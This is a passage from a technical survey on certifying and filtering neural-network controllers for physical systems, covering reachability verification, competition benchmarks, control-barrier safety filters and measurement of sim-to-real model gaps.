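Sometimes the invariant is obvious and the only question is whether the controller respects it. Take a car that is p metres from a wall, and let its controller pick a new velocity v every T seconds, with negative values meaning towards the wall. If the controller always picks v so that

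p + Tv > 0

then p stays above zero for ever. The left-hand side is the car's position at the next decision, so the car will be clear of the wall then. In between it moves at constant velocity from one positive position to another, so it can't touch the wall on the way. At the next decision the same argument applies again. The controller always has a permitted choice, because v = 0 satisfies the condition.

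A learned controller has to meet this condition at every p above zero. Suppose its network has learned v = −kp, so the car slows as it approaches the wall. Then p + Tv = (1 − kT)p, which is positive only if kT is less than 1. With decisions every half second, k = 1 halves the distance at each step, but k = 3 takes the car past the wall at the first step.

The argument also assumes that the car reaches its new velocity instantly and exactly. If the true velocity could differ from the requested one by 0.1 m/s toward the wall, the condition would have to be p + T(v − 0.1) > 0. Close to the wall, a command to stop would then no longer be enough, and the car would need to be able to back away.

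### What happens between the steps

The car's inequality covers the time between decisions only because the car moves at constant velocity between them. Suppose instead that the controller picks an acceleration once a second. The car is 1 m from the wall and approaching at 4.2 m/s, and the controller picks an acceleration of 8 m/s² away from the wall. With the wall at 0, the car's position after t seconds is 1 − 4.2t + 4t² metres. The car is 0.8 m from the wall at the next decision, but it hit the wall before then, since its position was −0.1 m about halfway through the second. A proof that checks only the decision times would wrongly certify this motion as safe.

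Bak and Tran checked for collisions once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at the same altitude, each at 1,200 feet per second, close at 2,400 feet per second and can cross the whole 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in 0.42 s, so a collision could occur between two checks. An analyst can deal with this by enlarging the zone. The closest approach is always within half a second of a check, and the distance changes by at most 1,200 feet in that time. A proof that the aircraft are at least 1,700 feet apart at every check would therefore rule out any approach closer than 500 feet in between. Bak and Tran note that similar enlargements could extend their analysis to continuous time, but they did not do this. The certificates from Kresse and colleagues already cover the motion between commands.

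A discrete-time model can also be wrong at the steps themselves. Verifiers often replace the continuous equation dx/dt = f(x) by the forward Euler rule

x(k + 1) = x(k) + f(x(k)) · Δt

which assumes that the rate of change at the start of a step lasts until the end of it. For a weight swinging on a frictionless spring this is never quite true, and the rule makes each swing too large. With the spring's natural frequency set to 1 radian per second and Δt = 0.1 s, the swing grows by about 0.5% per step, and after 50 steps it is 28% too large. The real swing doesn't grow at all. A proof about the Euler model carries over to the continuous system only if the analyst bounds this error, for example by including it in the disturbance set.

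### How large a system the tools can handle

Since about 2019, developers of closed-loop verifiers have compared their tools in ARCH-COMP, an annual "friendly competition." *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes results from five tools on 12 benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools on the same 12.

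The benchmarks are small, with at most 12 state variables and horizons of no more than 40 s. The cruise-control network has five layers of 20 neurons, and the spacecraft-docking network has two layers of 256. The sets of starting states can also be tiny. In the cruise-control benchmark, the following car's initial speed varies by only 0.2 m/s, so a proof covers one kind of encounter rather than a whole drive.

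CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, returned the same verdicts in both years. For CORA, the 12 benchmarks contain 23 separate problems. It proved 14, found violations in seven and left two unknown. One of the 14 proofs, for a pole balanced on a cart, covers only about 2.6% of the original starting set by volume, because CORA shrank the range of each of the four variables to 40% of its original length.

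The docking problem is one of the two unknowns. Simulated runs look stable, but the computed reachable set "explodes over time", so the overestimate is too large to show what the spacecraft would really do.

Two of the benchmarks show how much a verdict can depend on matters other than the size of the system:

- In a navigation task, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. CORA needed 412 s in 2026 to verify a conventionally trained controller, and had to split the starting set repeatedly. A second controller has the same architecture, but its training used sets of possible states instead of single states. CORA verified that one in about 2 s.
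- In an aircraft benchmark called VerticalCAS, a pilot follows climb and descent advisories but has some choice about how hard to accelerate. For one initial vertical speed, CORA proved the system safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and found a violation if the pilot picks the worst one.

A verification result can depend on how the tool models the controller's timing. In 2025, the verifier immrax modelled the networks as reacting continuously, while the other tools modelled them as issuing a command and holding it until the next sample. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute differing results on two benchmarks to this modelling choice.

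In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from nine of the ARCH-COMP 2025 systems, after converting the plants to discrete time with the Euler rule. They judged that eight of the specifications hold and four do not. CLIPPER certified six of the eight and was inconclusive on the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft. It computed reachable sets for the four failing problems as a test of speed and precision. None of the five comparison tools solved a problem that CLIPPER couldn't, although CORA was faster on the navigation tasks and often computed tighter sets.

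The two sets of results are worth comparing, because CORA's ARCH-COMP proofs are for continuous plants and CLIPPER's are for discretised ones:

| System | State variables | Time covered | CORA, continuous plant (2026) | CLIPPER, discretised plant (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | Proved | Proved |
| Unicycle-like car | 4 | 10 s | Proved | Proved |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | Proved | Proved |
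| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | Proved | Specification fails |
| Cart with rotating weight, two reach tasks | 4 | 5 s | Proved | Specification appears to fail |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Violated | Specification fails |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Proved | Unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Unknown | Unknown |

Changing the model seems to have reversed the result for the pendulum and the cart. Akinwande and colleagues warn that discretising a plant changes how the closed loop behaves. Their evidence for the cart is that sampled runs were not in the goal region at any step, but the continuous cart could still pass through it. The quadrotor was also harder in discrete time. Four of the six tools, including CORA and CLIPPER, were inconclusive on the discrete-time version, and the other two don't support it. A certificate's value as evidence that a method works on "the quadrotor" therefore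 depends on which model the certificate refers to.

Verifiers for networks alone handle a wider range of networks, including image classifiers, and have their own annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on seven ranked tools and 25 sets of benchmarks, which still include the ACAS Xu networks. The verifier α,β-CROWN came first.

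Under the scoring rules, a correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but in most cases nobody knows the right answer beforehand. When two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation has to produce an input that causes it. If the input checks out, the other tool was wrong. A false "holds" is therefore caught only if some tool finds a counterexample; otherwise it is scored as correct and earns 10 points.

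A tool that is sound in theory can still return a wrong verdict because of a programming mistake or rounding errors. Some methods in the competition aren't meant to be sound. For example, NNV included a statistical method for large networks that provides only probabilistic guarantees. Anyone relying on a certificate should find out which of the verifier's methods produced it.

### Repairing a controller that fails

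An engineer can retrain a controller that fails certification, but retraining changes the controller everywhere and may introduce new failures. In November 2026, Kresse and colleagues introduced ReachECO, a method that uses the failed proof to determine what to change.

It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and issue a single command throughout each one. Such controllers can still learn by ordinary training methods, and a program can change the command in one cell without affecting any other. The repair goes as follows:

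1. The verifier computes reachable sets step by step until it finds a group of states from which the controller's command could lead to a violation.
2. The program looks for a different command that avoids it. If there is none, the mistake happened earlier, so it goes back one step and looks for a safe sequence of commands that is one step longer.
3. Each safe sequence becomes a constraint on the commands in certain cells. Two constraints may demand different commands in the same cell, so a solver looks for one set of commands that satisfies all of them, staying close to the original where it can.
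4. Verification resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The program has to go back to earlier time steps because some states are irrecoverable. It records the ones it discovers to avoid analysing them twice. On a small cruise-control problem, recording them cut the average time for verification and repair from 163 s to 29 s. When Kresse and colleagues supplied the exact boundary of the irrecoverable states from the start, it took 3 s.

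On a larger version of the problem, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and certified them as safe for an unlimited horizon. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. For comparison, the researchers gave the original controllers 200,000 more steps of training aimed at safety, without telling the algorithm which states were irrecoverable. None of the resulting controllers was free of violations, even in simulation.

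ReachECO also certified three controllers for a version of the docking task, the benchmark that CORA and CLIPPER failed on. These controllers were different from the ones in those tests, and their cell structure makes them much easier to analyse than a conventional network. For the controller with the most unsafe behaviour, the program changed 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of one percent of the total.

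In a third task, steering a simulated car, the original controller had no violations in 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps and did not certify the controller. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 s, and the verifier certified the repaired controller. Sampled runs almost never visited several of the repaired regions. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the original controller would have failed there in rare cases that the sampling missed, or whether the violation existed only in the verifier's overestimate.

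If ReachECO returns a repaired controller, the certificate is as sound as the verifier's sets. If it returns "unknown", a safe repair may still exist, because the program may not have tried the right commands or its sets may have been too large. The three tasks have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues wrote part of the reachability calculation separately for each task. They name higher-dimensional systems as the most important remaining challenge.

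## Correcting unsafe actions while the controller runs

A developer who can't prove that a network is safe can instead check each command it outputs. A safety filter replaces any command that, according to a model of the plant, could lead to a violation.

Fighter aircraft already carry a filter of this kind. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 feet in under 10 seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system overrode a human pilot, but the same arrangement works with a neural network.

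The safety proof for a filter has to hold for any command the network might propose, so nobody has to analyse the network, and retraining it doesn't invalidate the proof. The proof is still about a model of the system, and it still needs an invariant, because the filter has to step in before the system reaches a state from which it can't recover.

### Switching to a fallback controller

The oldest design keeps a simple fallback controller ready, such as full braking, and hands over to it at the last safe moment. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, used one on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The fallback pushes the pendulum back towards upright, harder the further it leans, up to the motor's limit. Every 0.05 s, the filter does the following:

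1. It simulates one step with the network's command. If the pendulum would pass 1 radian, the fallback takes over.
2. Otherwise, it simulates up to 100 more steps, or 5 s, with the fallback in charge.
3. If the pendulum would pass 1 radian during those steps, the fallback takes over now. If not, the network's command goes through.

Every accepted command therefore leads to a state from which the fallback has worked in simulation. But the simulation covers only 5 s. For the guarantee to hold indefinitely, the filter must also check that the simulated run ends in an invariant set, such as a standstill.

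Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, used this stricter check on a simulated car that had to stay inside a walled square and, in one of two tasks, also avoid pillars. No violations occurred during training in either task, over five training runs each. They also tried a filter that skips the simulation and uses a neural network to judge whether the state is safe. This filter allowed some violations because the network's estimates were sometimes wrong. Both experiments took place in a simulator, so the absence of violations under the stricter check is weak evidence of how well it would handle a model gap.

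### Choosing from a permitted list

If the controller has only a few possible commands, the filter can remove the unsafe ones before the controller chooses. Take the car from the previous section, which is p metres from a wall and picks a new velocity every half second. Suppose p is 0.3 and the options are −1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5 m/s, where negative velocities are towards the wall. After half a second the car would be at −0.2, 0.05, 0.3 or 0.55 m. The filter removes the first option, and the car takes whichever of the other three the network scores highest.

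Hamilton and colleagues call this preemptive shielding. When the model has a finite number of states, a program can compute every list in advance. If commands vary continuously, however, the filter can only test a sample of them. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried a version that sampled 1,025 commands, discarded those that failed a learned safety check, and used the remaining command closest to the controller's proposal. This kept 96.88% of runs safe on a simulated car task, while a neural network trained to produce the correction directly kept all runs safe and was 18 times faster.

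### Making the smallest correction

The third design changes the command only as much as safety requires. It uses a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. (The barrier certificate B in the previous section had the opposite sign.) The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Far from the boundary h is large, so it may fall quickly. As the system approaches the boundary h has to fall more and more slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. If some available command meets this condition in every state, h is a control barrier function.

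Suppose that the plant follows dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, f is what the plant does by itself and g is the effect of the command. At every step the filter then solves this problem:

minimise ‖u − u_net‖² over all commands u

subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

Here u_net is the network's proposed action and ∇h is the gradient of h, so the left side of the constraint is dh/dt written out. Minimizing a squared distance under linear constraints is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly.

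For a robot that directly controls its velocity v at distance p from a wall, the model is dp/dt = v. With h = p, the condition becomes v ≥ −αp, and the solution is the larger of v_net and −αp. With α = 2 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s from 1 m away, but at only up to 0.2 m/s from 10 cm away. If the network's approach speed always exceeds the filter's limit, then p = p₀e^(−2t), where p₀ is the starting distance, so the robot keeps getting closer to the wall but never touches it.

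In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in two dimensions for a point moving among obstacles. Their simulation runs in discrete time steps, but the barrier condition is defined for continuous time. They prove that the resulting error approaches zero as the steps get shorter, and recommend steps of 0.01 s or less.

The designer controls how early the filter intervenes by choosing the constant α. According to *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025), filters based only on an invariant set typically do nothing until the system reaches the edge of the set. The paper converts the set into a barrier function to get the same adjustable behaviour. Finding a barrier function without such a method is often difficult, according to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), which adds that barrier filters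 can run much faster than predictive filters, which plan ahead at every step. In its experiments, filtering every command, penalising corrections and restarting from safe states made training five times slower.

### What happens when the model is wrong

Think of the wall as a painted line that the robot must not cross, and suppose that the floor slopes slightly towards it. The true motion is

dp/dt = v + d

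where d is a drift that the model leaves out. The filter still enforces v ≥ −αp. If the network keeps asking for full speed ahead and the drift is D towards the line, then

dp/dt = −αp − D

and p settles where the right-hand side is zero, at p = −D/α. With D = 0.1 m/s and α = 2 per second, the robot ends up 5 cm past the line. Starting from 1 m away it crosses after about 1.5 s. The filter's program has no bug, and every command satisfied the condition that the filter was built to enforce.

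The repair is to require

v ≥ −αp + D

Then dp/dt is at least −αp for any drift up to D, and the original argument holds again. The extra D has the same effect as moving the line D/α, or 5 cm, closer to the robot. On a level floor, the robot therefore stops 5 cm short unnecessarily. If it is placed 2 cm from the line, the filter backs it away.

Someone has to choose D, the disturbance set in this example. If the true drift is 0.15 m/s, the repaired filter lets the robot go 2.5 cm past the line. A larger α would reduce the error. At 10 per second, the original filter would overshoot by only 1 cm, but it would also let the robot approach at 10 m/s from a metre away, and few robots could stop in that distance.

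An error in the position estimate can also let the robot cross the line. If the sensor overestimates the distance to the line by 3 cm, the filter holds the robot back from a line 3 cm beyond the real one, and no choice of α corrects this. The robot settles 8 cm past the line when the drift is also present. The designer can subtract the largest possible sensor error from each reading, but this keeps the robot another 3 cm back from the line when the sensor is accurate.

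Hobbs and colleagues advise designers to include such uncertainties explicitly in the model. Wabersich and colleagues do so for their filter and prove that it keeps the system within its limits under any disturbance within a stated bound. They also offer a faster, learned approximation of the filter for machines with little computing time, but the proof covers only the exact version. Readers of a safety claim about such a machine therefore need to know which version it runs.

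### When no safe command exists

The wall filter is designed for a robot that can change its velocity instantly. Suppose the robot can accelerate or brake at no more than 1 m/s², and that α is 3 per second. The robot starts from rest 1 m from the line and accelerates towards it. The filter first intervenes 37 cm from the line, when the robot is moving at 1.12 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 63 cm, so the filter acts too late, and the robot overshoots the line by about 26 cm even under full braking.

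Zhang and colleagues ran almost exactly this test in simulation, with a reward that drew the controller towards the boundary. Among runs that started where a violation was avoidable, a barrier filter that ignored the acceleration limit kept 99.95% safe with α = 0.5 and none with α = 3. Following v = −αp requires a deceleration of α²p. With α = 0.5, this never exceeds 0.5 m/s² within 2 m of the boundary, which is well within the limit.

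A designer can add the actuator limits to the quadratic program so that the filter chooses only commands the machine can carry out, but the program may then have no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that certify in advance a region of states where a solution always exists. The tests are for linear systems, and most also require the safety limits to be linear. Even if the program has a solution at the current state, it may have none at the next. For one form of the filter, the paper proves that a solution continues to exist as the system moves.

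Outside such a region, the designer has to decide what the filter does when every option is bad. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs to choose the command with the smallest predicted harm. They tested it on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to keep its whole body out of a protected area, such as the space where a person is standing. Falling over didn't count as a violation. In one task the robot walked, and in the other it also got a push at the start of each run. They compared the result with barrier filters that treat the robot as a point with a chosen velocity. Each figure is the share of 4,096 runs without a violation:

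| Filter | Walking | Walking after a push |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 21.53% |
| Barrier filter, α = 0 | 99.95% | 84.52% |
| Barrier filter, α = 1 | 99.71% | 78.56% |
| Barrier filter, α = 5 | 94.80% | 60.11% |
| Zhang and colleagues' learned filter | 99.95% | 85.45% |

With α = 0, the barrier filter forbids any movement towards the protected area, but the robot still entered it in two of the walking runs. The cause was again unmodelled drift, since a walking humanoid doesn't follow velocity commands exactly.

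After a hard push, the learned filter sometimes makes the robot fall away from the person instead of trying to keep it balanced. It scored highest in that task, but about one run in seven still ended in a violation. Some of those violations may have been unavoidable, since nobody knows which pushes a perfect controller could have handled. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on a real humanoid but collected no safety statistics, and they claim no formal guarantee for it.

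### Controllers that come to rely on the filter

A filter can also change what the network learns. If the filter corrects every dangerous command during training, the network is never trained on the consequences of its mistakes, so it may keep making them. Yang and colleagues measured this on the task of moving a point among obstacles. They trained four controllers, covering every combination of training with or without the filter and with or without a penalty for proposing commands that the filter would have to change. The table shows how often each controller reached its goal in 1,000 random test environments.

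| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the controller trained with the filter alone did worse than a controller trained without one. Adding the penalty removed most of this dependence. Yang and colleagues then took controllers trained with both and ran them without the filter on a real humanoid, partly because noisy position estimates make filters hard to use on hardware. The robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. But without the filter, no component overrules a bad command, and 7.3% of runs in the simulated test failed.

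Controllers trained with a safety filter don't always come to depend on it. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 controllers on the pendulum and on two versions of a spacecraft-docking task, and tested them with the filter on and off. The pendulum controllers succeeded every time either way. On the two-dimensional docking task, controllers trained with one kind of fallback filter succeeded in 92% of tests with it and 34% without it. With a penalty for triggering the filter, the figures were 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, controllers trained with the penalty did about equally well with and without the filter. Even within one set-up, whether a controller became dependent varied with the random numbers used in training.

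The docking filter also shows why a reader should compare the filter's constraint with the one in the claim. It enforced a speed limit of about 0.2 + 0.002d m/s, where d is the distance to the target in metres. This allows 0.24 m/s at 20 m, but the task counted a spacecraft as crashed if it came within 20 m at more than 0.2 m/s, so a controller could obey the filter's limit throughout and still fail.

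Hamilton and colleagues are sceptical of much research on safe learning. When they tried to reproduce earlier comparisons from the original code, they found that some researchers had given their own method easier starting states or more careful tuning than the competing methods. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared when Hamilton and colleagues corrected for this.

A controller's dependence on the filter need not matter if the filter is always on. Oh and colleagues analyze a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe command with a safe one and never alters a safe command. They prove that training with such a filter causes no violations, and that the best controller trained and used with it performs as well in the long run as the best controller that never violates the constraint. They recommend training with the most permissive filter available and using the same one in deployment.

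The theorem needs the largest possible invariant, which standard numerical methods can compute only for systems with up to about six continuous state variables. Real filters are approximations. A safety claim should therefore cover the controller and filter together, including what happens if the filter crashes or someone switches it off. *Learning When to Act* (2026), which trains controllers that also choose how long to wait before the next command, gives another sign of how closely the two can be linked. Removing the filter from the cart-and-pole task cut the average wait from 0.308 s to 0.167 s and roughly doubled a measure of how far the system strayed from its target.

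### What can be guaranteed when the dynamics are unknown

All the filters described so far predict what a command will do. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (Ray, Nakahira and Kar, 2024) examines how little information about the plant a filter needs to prevent every violation. It assumes that f, the plant's own motion, is completely unknown and that g, the effect of the commands, is partly known.

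The paper's first theorem shows that a controller with access only to the current state can't guarantee safety. If the robot is exactly on the painted line, then whatever velocity the controller commands, some drift is strong enough to carry the robot over, and the current state doesn't rule that drift out.

By the second theorem, an arbitrarily short recent history is enough to correct an unsafe command. Suppose the robot's last command was −0.3 m/s and its measured velocity was −0.5 m/s. The drift is then −0.2 m/s, so any command above 0.2 m/s will move the robot away from the line. The drift can't jump from one instant to the next, so a controller that repeats this calculation continuously doesn't have to learn the full dynamics. If the motors' strength is uncertain, the controller makes a larger correction to allow for the weakest case.

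The conditions require the controller to measure the full state and its rate of change exactly, act in continuous time and issue commands as large as needed. Ray and colleagues leave discrete time and random noise to future work. The commands must also be able to change every state variable independently. This excludes a car whose controller sets the acceleration, because acceleration has no immediate effect on position. It also seems to exclude one of their own examples, a bicycle with two state variables and a single steering command.

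In simulation, the method kept an unstable one-variable system within its limit of 0.2 from a start at 0.1999, before five rival methods had enough data to act safely. It also had no reported violations in simulations of a car with four state variables and one steering command. The theorem's conditions don't hold for the car, so that result was observed rather than guaranteed by the theorem.

Other researchers start with more knowledge and accept weaker guarantees. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) calls the problem "generally unfeasible" without any knowledge of the dynamics, reward and constraints, and assumes that the engineer already has some safe controller settings. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) assumes that the system is stable and meets its constraints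 with a margin, either when the controller does nothing or under a simple controller the engineer already has. It guarantees the constraints only with a stated probability. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) uses commands that are safe for every model in a set of candidates. Its guarantee is also probabilistic, and requires that the set contain the true dynamics and that the system start in a known safe region.

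A known safe controller can also be the starting point for training. In December 2025, Cao and Borrelli (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, introduced a method that filters changes to the network instead of individual commands. It needs a safety score G(θ) for the network's weights θ, with zero or less meaning safe, and works as follows:

1. The controller's output is the command of a trusted backup controller plus a correction from a neural network. The network's last layer starts at zero, so at first the combination behaves exactly like the backup.
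2. An ordinary training step proposes a change Δ to the weights.
3. The program computes the safety score for the proposed weights and compares it with the scores of other recent candidates.
4. It looks for the combination of these candidates that is closest to the proposed change and still provably safe. If no useful change qualifies, the weights stay as they are.

The proof in step 4 rests on an assumption about how sharply the score can curve:

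G(θ + Δ) ≤ G(θ) + ∇G(θ) · Δ + (L/2)‖Δ‖²

If L is large enough, each update turns one safe controller into another, so by induction every controller in the sequence is safe. Cao and Borrelli estimate L from the steepest change seen so far. They acknowledge that this estimate is optimistic, and they raise it when they observe a violation of the assumption.

The method was tested on a simulated object with a position and a velocity, using a teacher whose commands were deliberately too aggressive and noisy. The network learned to imitate the teacher where this was harmless. In sampled tests, it still brought the object safely to its target from everywhere the backup could.

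The test used a known linear model, and the program checked safety only on a 50 × 50 grid of states. Position and velocity each ran from −15 to 15, so neighbouring grid points were about 0.6 apart, and the check didn't cover the states between them. Step 3 would also be a problem on a real machine without a model, because scoring a proposed change would mean running the new controller before knowing whether it was safe.

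## Measuring how far the real system departs from the model

The filter that held the robot back from the painted line worked only if its designer allowed for enough drift. The most direct way to choose that allowance is to measure the drift on the robot itself. Any other disturbance set needs similar evidence that it includes the disturbances that will act on the real system.

### Comparing one step at a time

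Suppose that the model of the robot is

next p = p + vT

where p is the distance to the line, v is the commanded velocity and T is 0.1 s. The designer places the robot 1 m from the line and commands −0.5 m/s. The model predicts a distance of 0.95 m after one step, but the robot ends up at 0.94 m. The one-step error is 1 cm, which corresponds to a drift of 0.1 m/s towards the line. The designer repeats this from other positions with other commands and keeps the largest error, W. The enlarged model is

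next p = p + vT + w, with w anywhere between −W and W

and it allows for every measurement in the record.

The model and the robot must start each comparison from the same state and receive the same command. If they ran side by side for ten seconds, a drift of 0.1 m/s would put them 1 m apart, and the designer couldn't tell a small error at every step from a single large one. A feedback controller would also send them different commands as soon as their positions differed.

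Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, applied this method to a four-legged robot and to a wheeled robot in the Robotarium, a remote-access robotics laboratory at Georgia Tech. They modelled both as a unicycle, which has only a position and a heading and follows its commanded speed and turning rate exactly. The four-legged robot also has joints, so they compared only the variables it shares with the model. The robot's walking controller runs 1,000 times a second and the model runs 10 times a second, so each model step spans 100 controller steps.

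They collected each observation as follows:

1. They drove the robot to within 10 cm of a random position, stopped it and recorded its state.
2. They issued a random command and measured the error after one model step.
3. They held the command for another second or so, so that the next observation would be effectively independent of this one.

### What the largest error establishes

The largest of N errors comes with a probability statement. Let ε be a small fraction, such as 0.005, and consider the largest fraction ε of all the errors that this sampling procedure could produce. The chance that N independent samples all miss that group is (1 − ε)ᴺ. If at least one sample falls in it, the largest observed error is at least as big as all the errors outside it. So, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ,

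P(a new error is no larger than the largest of the N) ≥ 1 − ε

The same arithmetic applies to a run of trials without a failure. Akella and colleagues used 600 samples for the Robotarium. Since 0.995⁶⁰⁰ is about 0.05, their bound covers at least 99.5% of errors with 95% confidence. For the four-legged robot, they used 100 samples, so the bound covers at least 97% of errors with the same confidence.

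The Robotarium bound was 0.198, which combines position errors in metres with heading errors in radians. It is about twice the largest turn a single command can specify. A larger collection of 2,400 observations confirmed that the bound exceeded the 99.5% cutoff. These observations came from the same sampling procedure, so they support the arithmetic but provide no evidence about conditions the procedure left out.

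Akella and colleagues then developed controllers in simulation, adding a random disturbance from the measured range at every step. The robots had to reach a goal among obstacles, and the Robotarium robot also had to avoid three moving robots. Once a controller had a simulated success probability of at least 99%, with 95% confidence, they tested it on the hardware without further tuning. All 40 Robotarium runs and all 10 runs of the four-legged robot succeeded.

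This is good evidence that the method is useful, but no theorem connects the two probability statements to the safety of a whole hardware run. The first statement covers one step, while the simulated runs lasted up to 200. If the real error exceeded the bound 0.5% of the time, independently at each step, the chance of staying within it for 200 steps would be 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. A single larger error doesn't necessarily cause a collision, which may be why the robots did much better than 37%.

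The other difficulty is that they drew the disturbances independently at random. A sloping floor pushes the robot the same way at every step, so a push of 1 cm per step puts it 1 m off course after 100 steps. Independent random pushes between −1 and 1 cm mostly cancel out, typically adding up to about 6 cm after 100 steps. A controller can therefore pass the random test and fail on a slope, even though every push on the slope is within the measured range. A robust proof would also cover the steady push.

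### A gap that depends on state and command

A single bound has to be large enough for the worst situation. If a robot follows slow commands to within 2 mm but fast ones only to within 1 cm, the designer must assume 1 cm everywhere, and the controller will be needlessly cautious when moving slowly.

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, replaced the single number with a function γ(x, u) of the state x and command u. They measured the error on a grid of states, for every available command, and fitted a simple formula that is at least as large as every measured error. To cover states between the grid points, they added an allowance:

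γ(x, u) = fitted formula(x, u) + (L₁ + L₂) · r

Every state is within a distance r of a grid point. Over that distance the true error can rise by at most L₁r and the fitted formula can fall by at most L₂r, where L₁ and L₂ are Lipschitz constants. The formula plus L₁r and L₂r is therefore at least as large as the true error everywhere in the region, including at unsampled points.

On a pendulum, reducing r from 0.0110 to 0.0022 cut the largest bound on the angular-velocity error from 0.2028 to 0.0555 radians per second. Collecting the data on the finer grid and fitting the formula took about 1.9 hours. Making a grid five times finer requires 25 times as many points for the pendulum, which has two state variables, but about 244 million times as many for a drone with 12 state variables.

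The pendulum's angle had to stay between 0 and 0.2 radians, and its angular velocity between −0.5 and 0.5 radians per second. A controller designed without γ broke these limits in the PyBullet physics simulator. A controller designed with γ stayed within them but had a smaller invariant. The two test runs started from different states, and Sangeerth and colleagues explain that both controllers would have succeeded from a state inside both invariants. Enlarging the disturbance set therefore improved the claim partly by making it cover fewer starting states.

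They claim "100% correctness guarantees" for γ, whereas Akella and colleagues give a probabilistic bound. But L₁ describes the unknown system and was estimated from a finite set of measurements, so the guarantee has the same weakness as those for the Moroccan houses and the buffer strip.

The fitted formula can also have the wrong shape, which makes γ unnecessarily large. To avoid this, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, used a neural network with a limit on its slope. They tested it on a wheeled robot that can move in any direction. For each 0.3 s step, the network's values were at most 0.11 m along one axis and 0.08 m along the other. By the paper's formula, the allowance for unsampled points is about 0.2 m, mostly because the slope limit is fairly high. The total for the first axis is then up to 0.31 m, which is more than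 the 0.3 m the robot can travel along an axis in one step. Data collection and training took about a day and a half.

### When a simulator stands in for reality

Both studies took their "real" measurements from a physics simulator, either PyBullet or Gazebo, and assumed that the simulator was close to reality. They therefore measured only how far the equations differ from the simulator, which is at most γ₁ per step. If the simulator differs from the physical machine by at most γ₂ per step, the equations can differ from the machine by as much as γ₁ + γ₂.

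A laboratory experiment shows that agreement between two models can be misleading. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) trained two controllers to balance a pendulum on a cart, one using a simplified linear model and the other using a detailed model of their equipment. The first controller behaved almost the same in both models, although in the detailed model the cart went slightly past its limit of 0.2 m from the centre.

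On the physical cart, the controller trained on the linear model failed in three of five runs. In one the pendulum fell within 5 seconds, in another the cart ran off the track after about 4 seconds, and in the third the pendulum stayed balanced for nearly 30 seconds before the cart left the track. In the other two runs the pendulum stayed up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart never stopped shaking. The controller trained on the detailed model balanced the pendulum and recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees. Xu and Tran suspect that the linear model failed because it ignored damping in the cart's motion.

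The researchers also simulated 80,979 starting states from a much wider range. The first controller stabilised the system from 33% of them in the linear model but 20% in the detailed one, so the two models could agree closely in an ordinary run and disagree elsewhere. The researchers searched for starting states near earlier successes, so these percentages aren't success rates for ordinary use.

### From one step to a whole run

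Small errors can grow over a run, so *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) compares whole trajectories. It gives each run a robustness value, such as a vehicle's smallest distance from a wall. If the real vehicle is never more than 30 cm from where the model puts it, a run with 1 m of clearance in the model has at least 70 cm in reality. For some classes of stable system, the difference between trajectories can be derived from the equations. For others, the paper estimates it by running both systems, so the estimate again depends on which runs are sampled.

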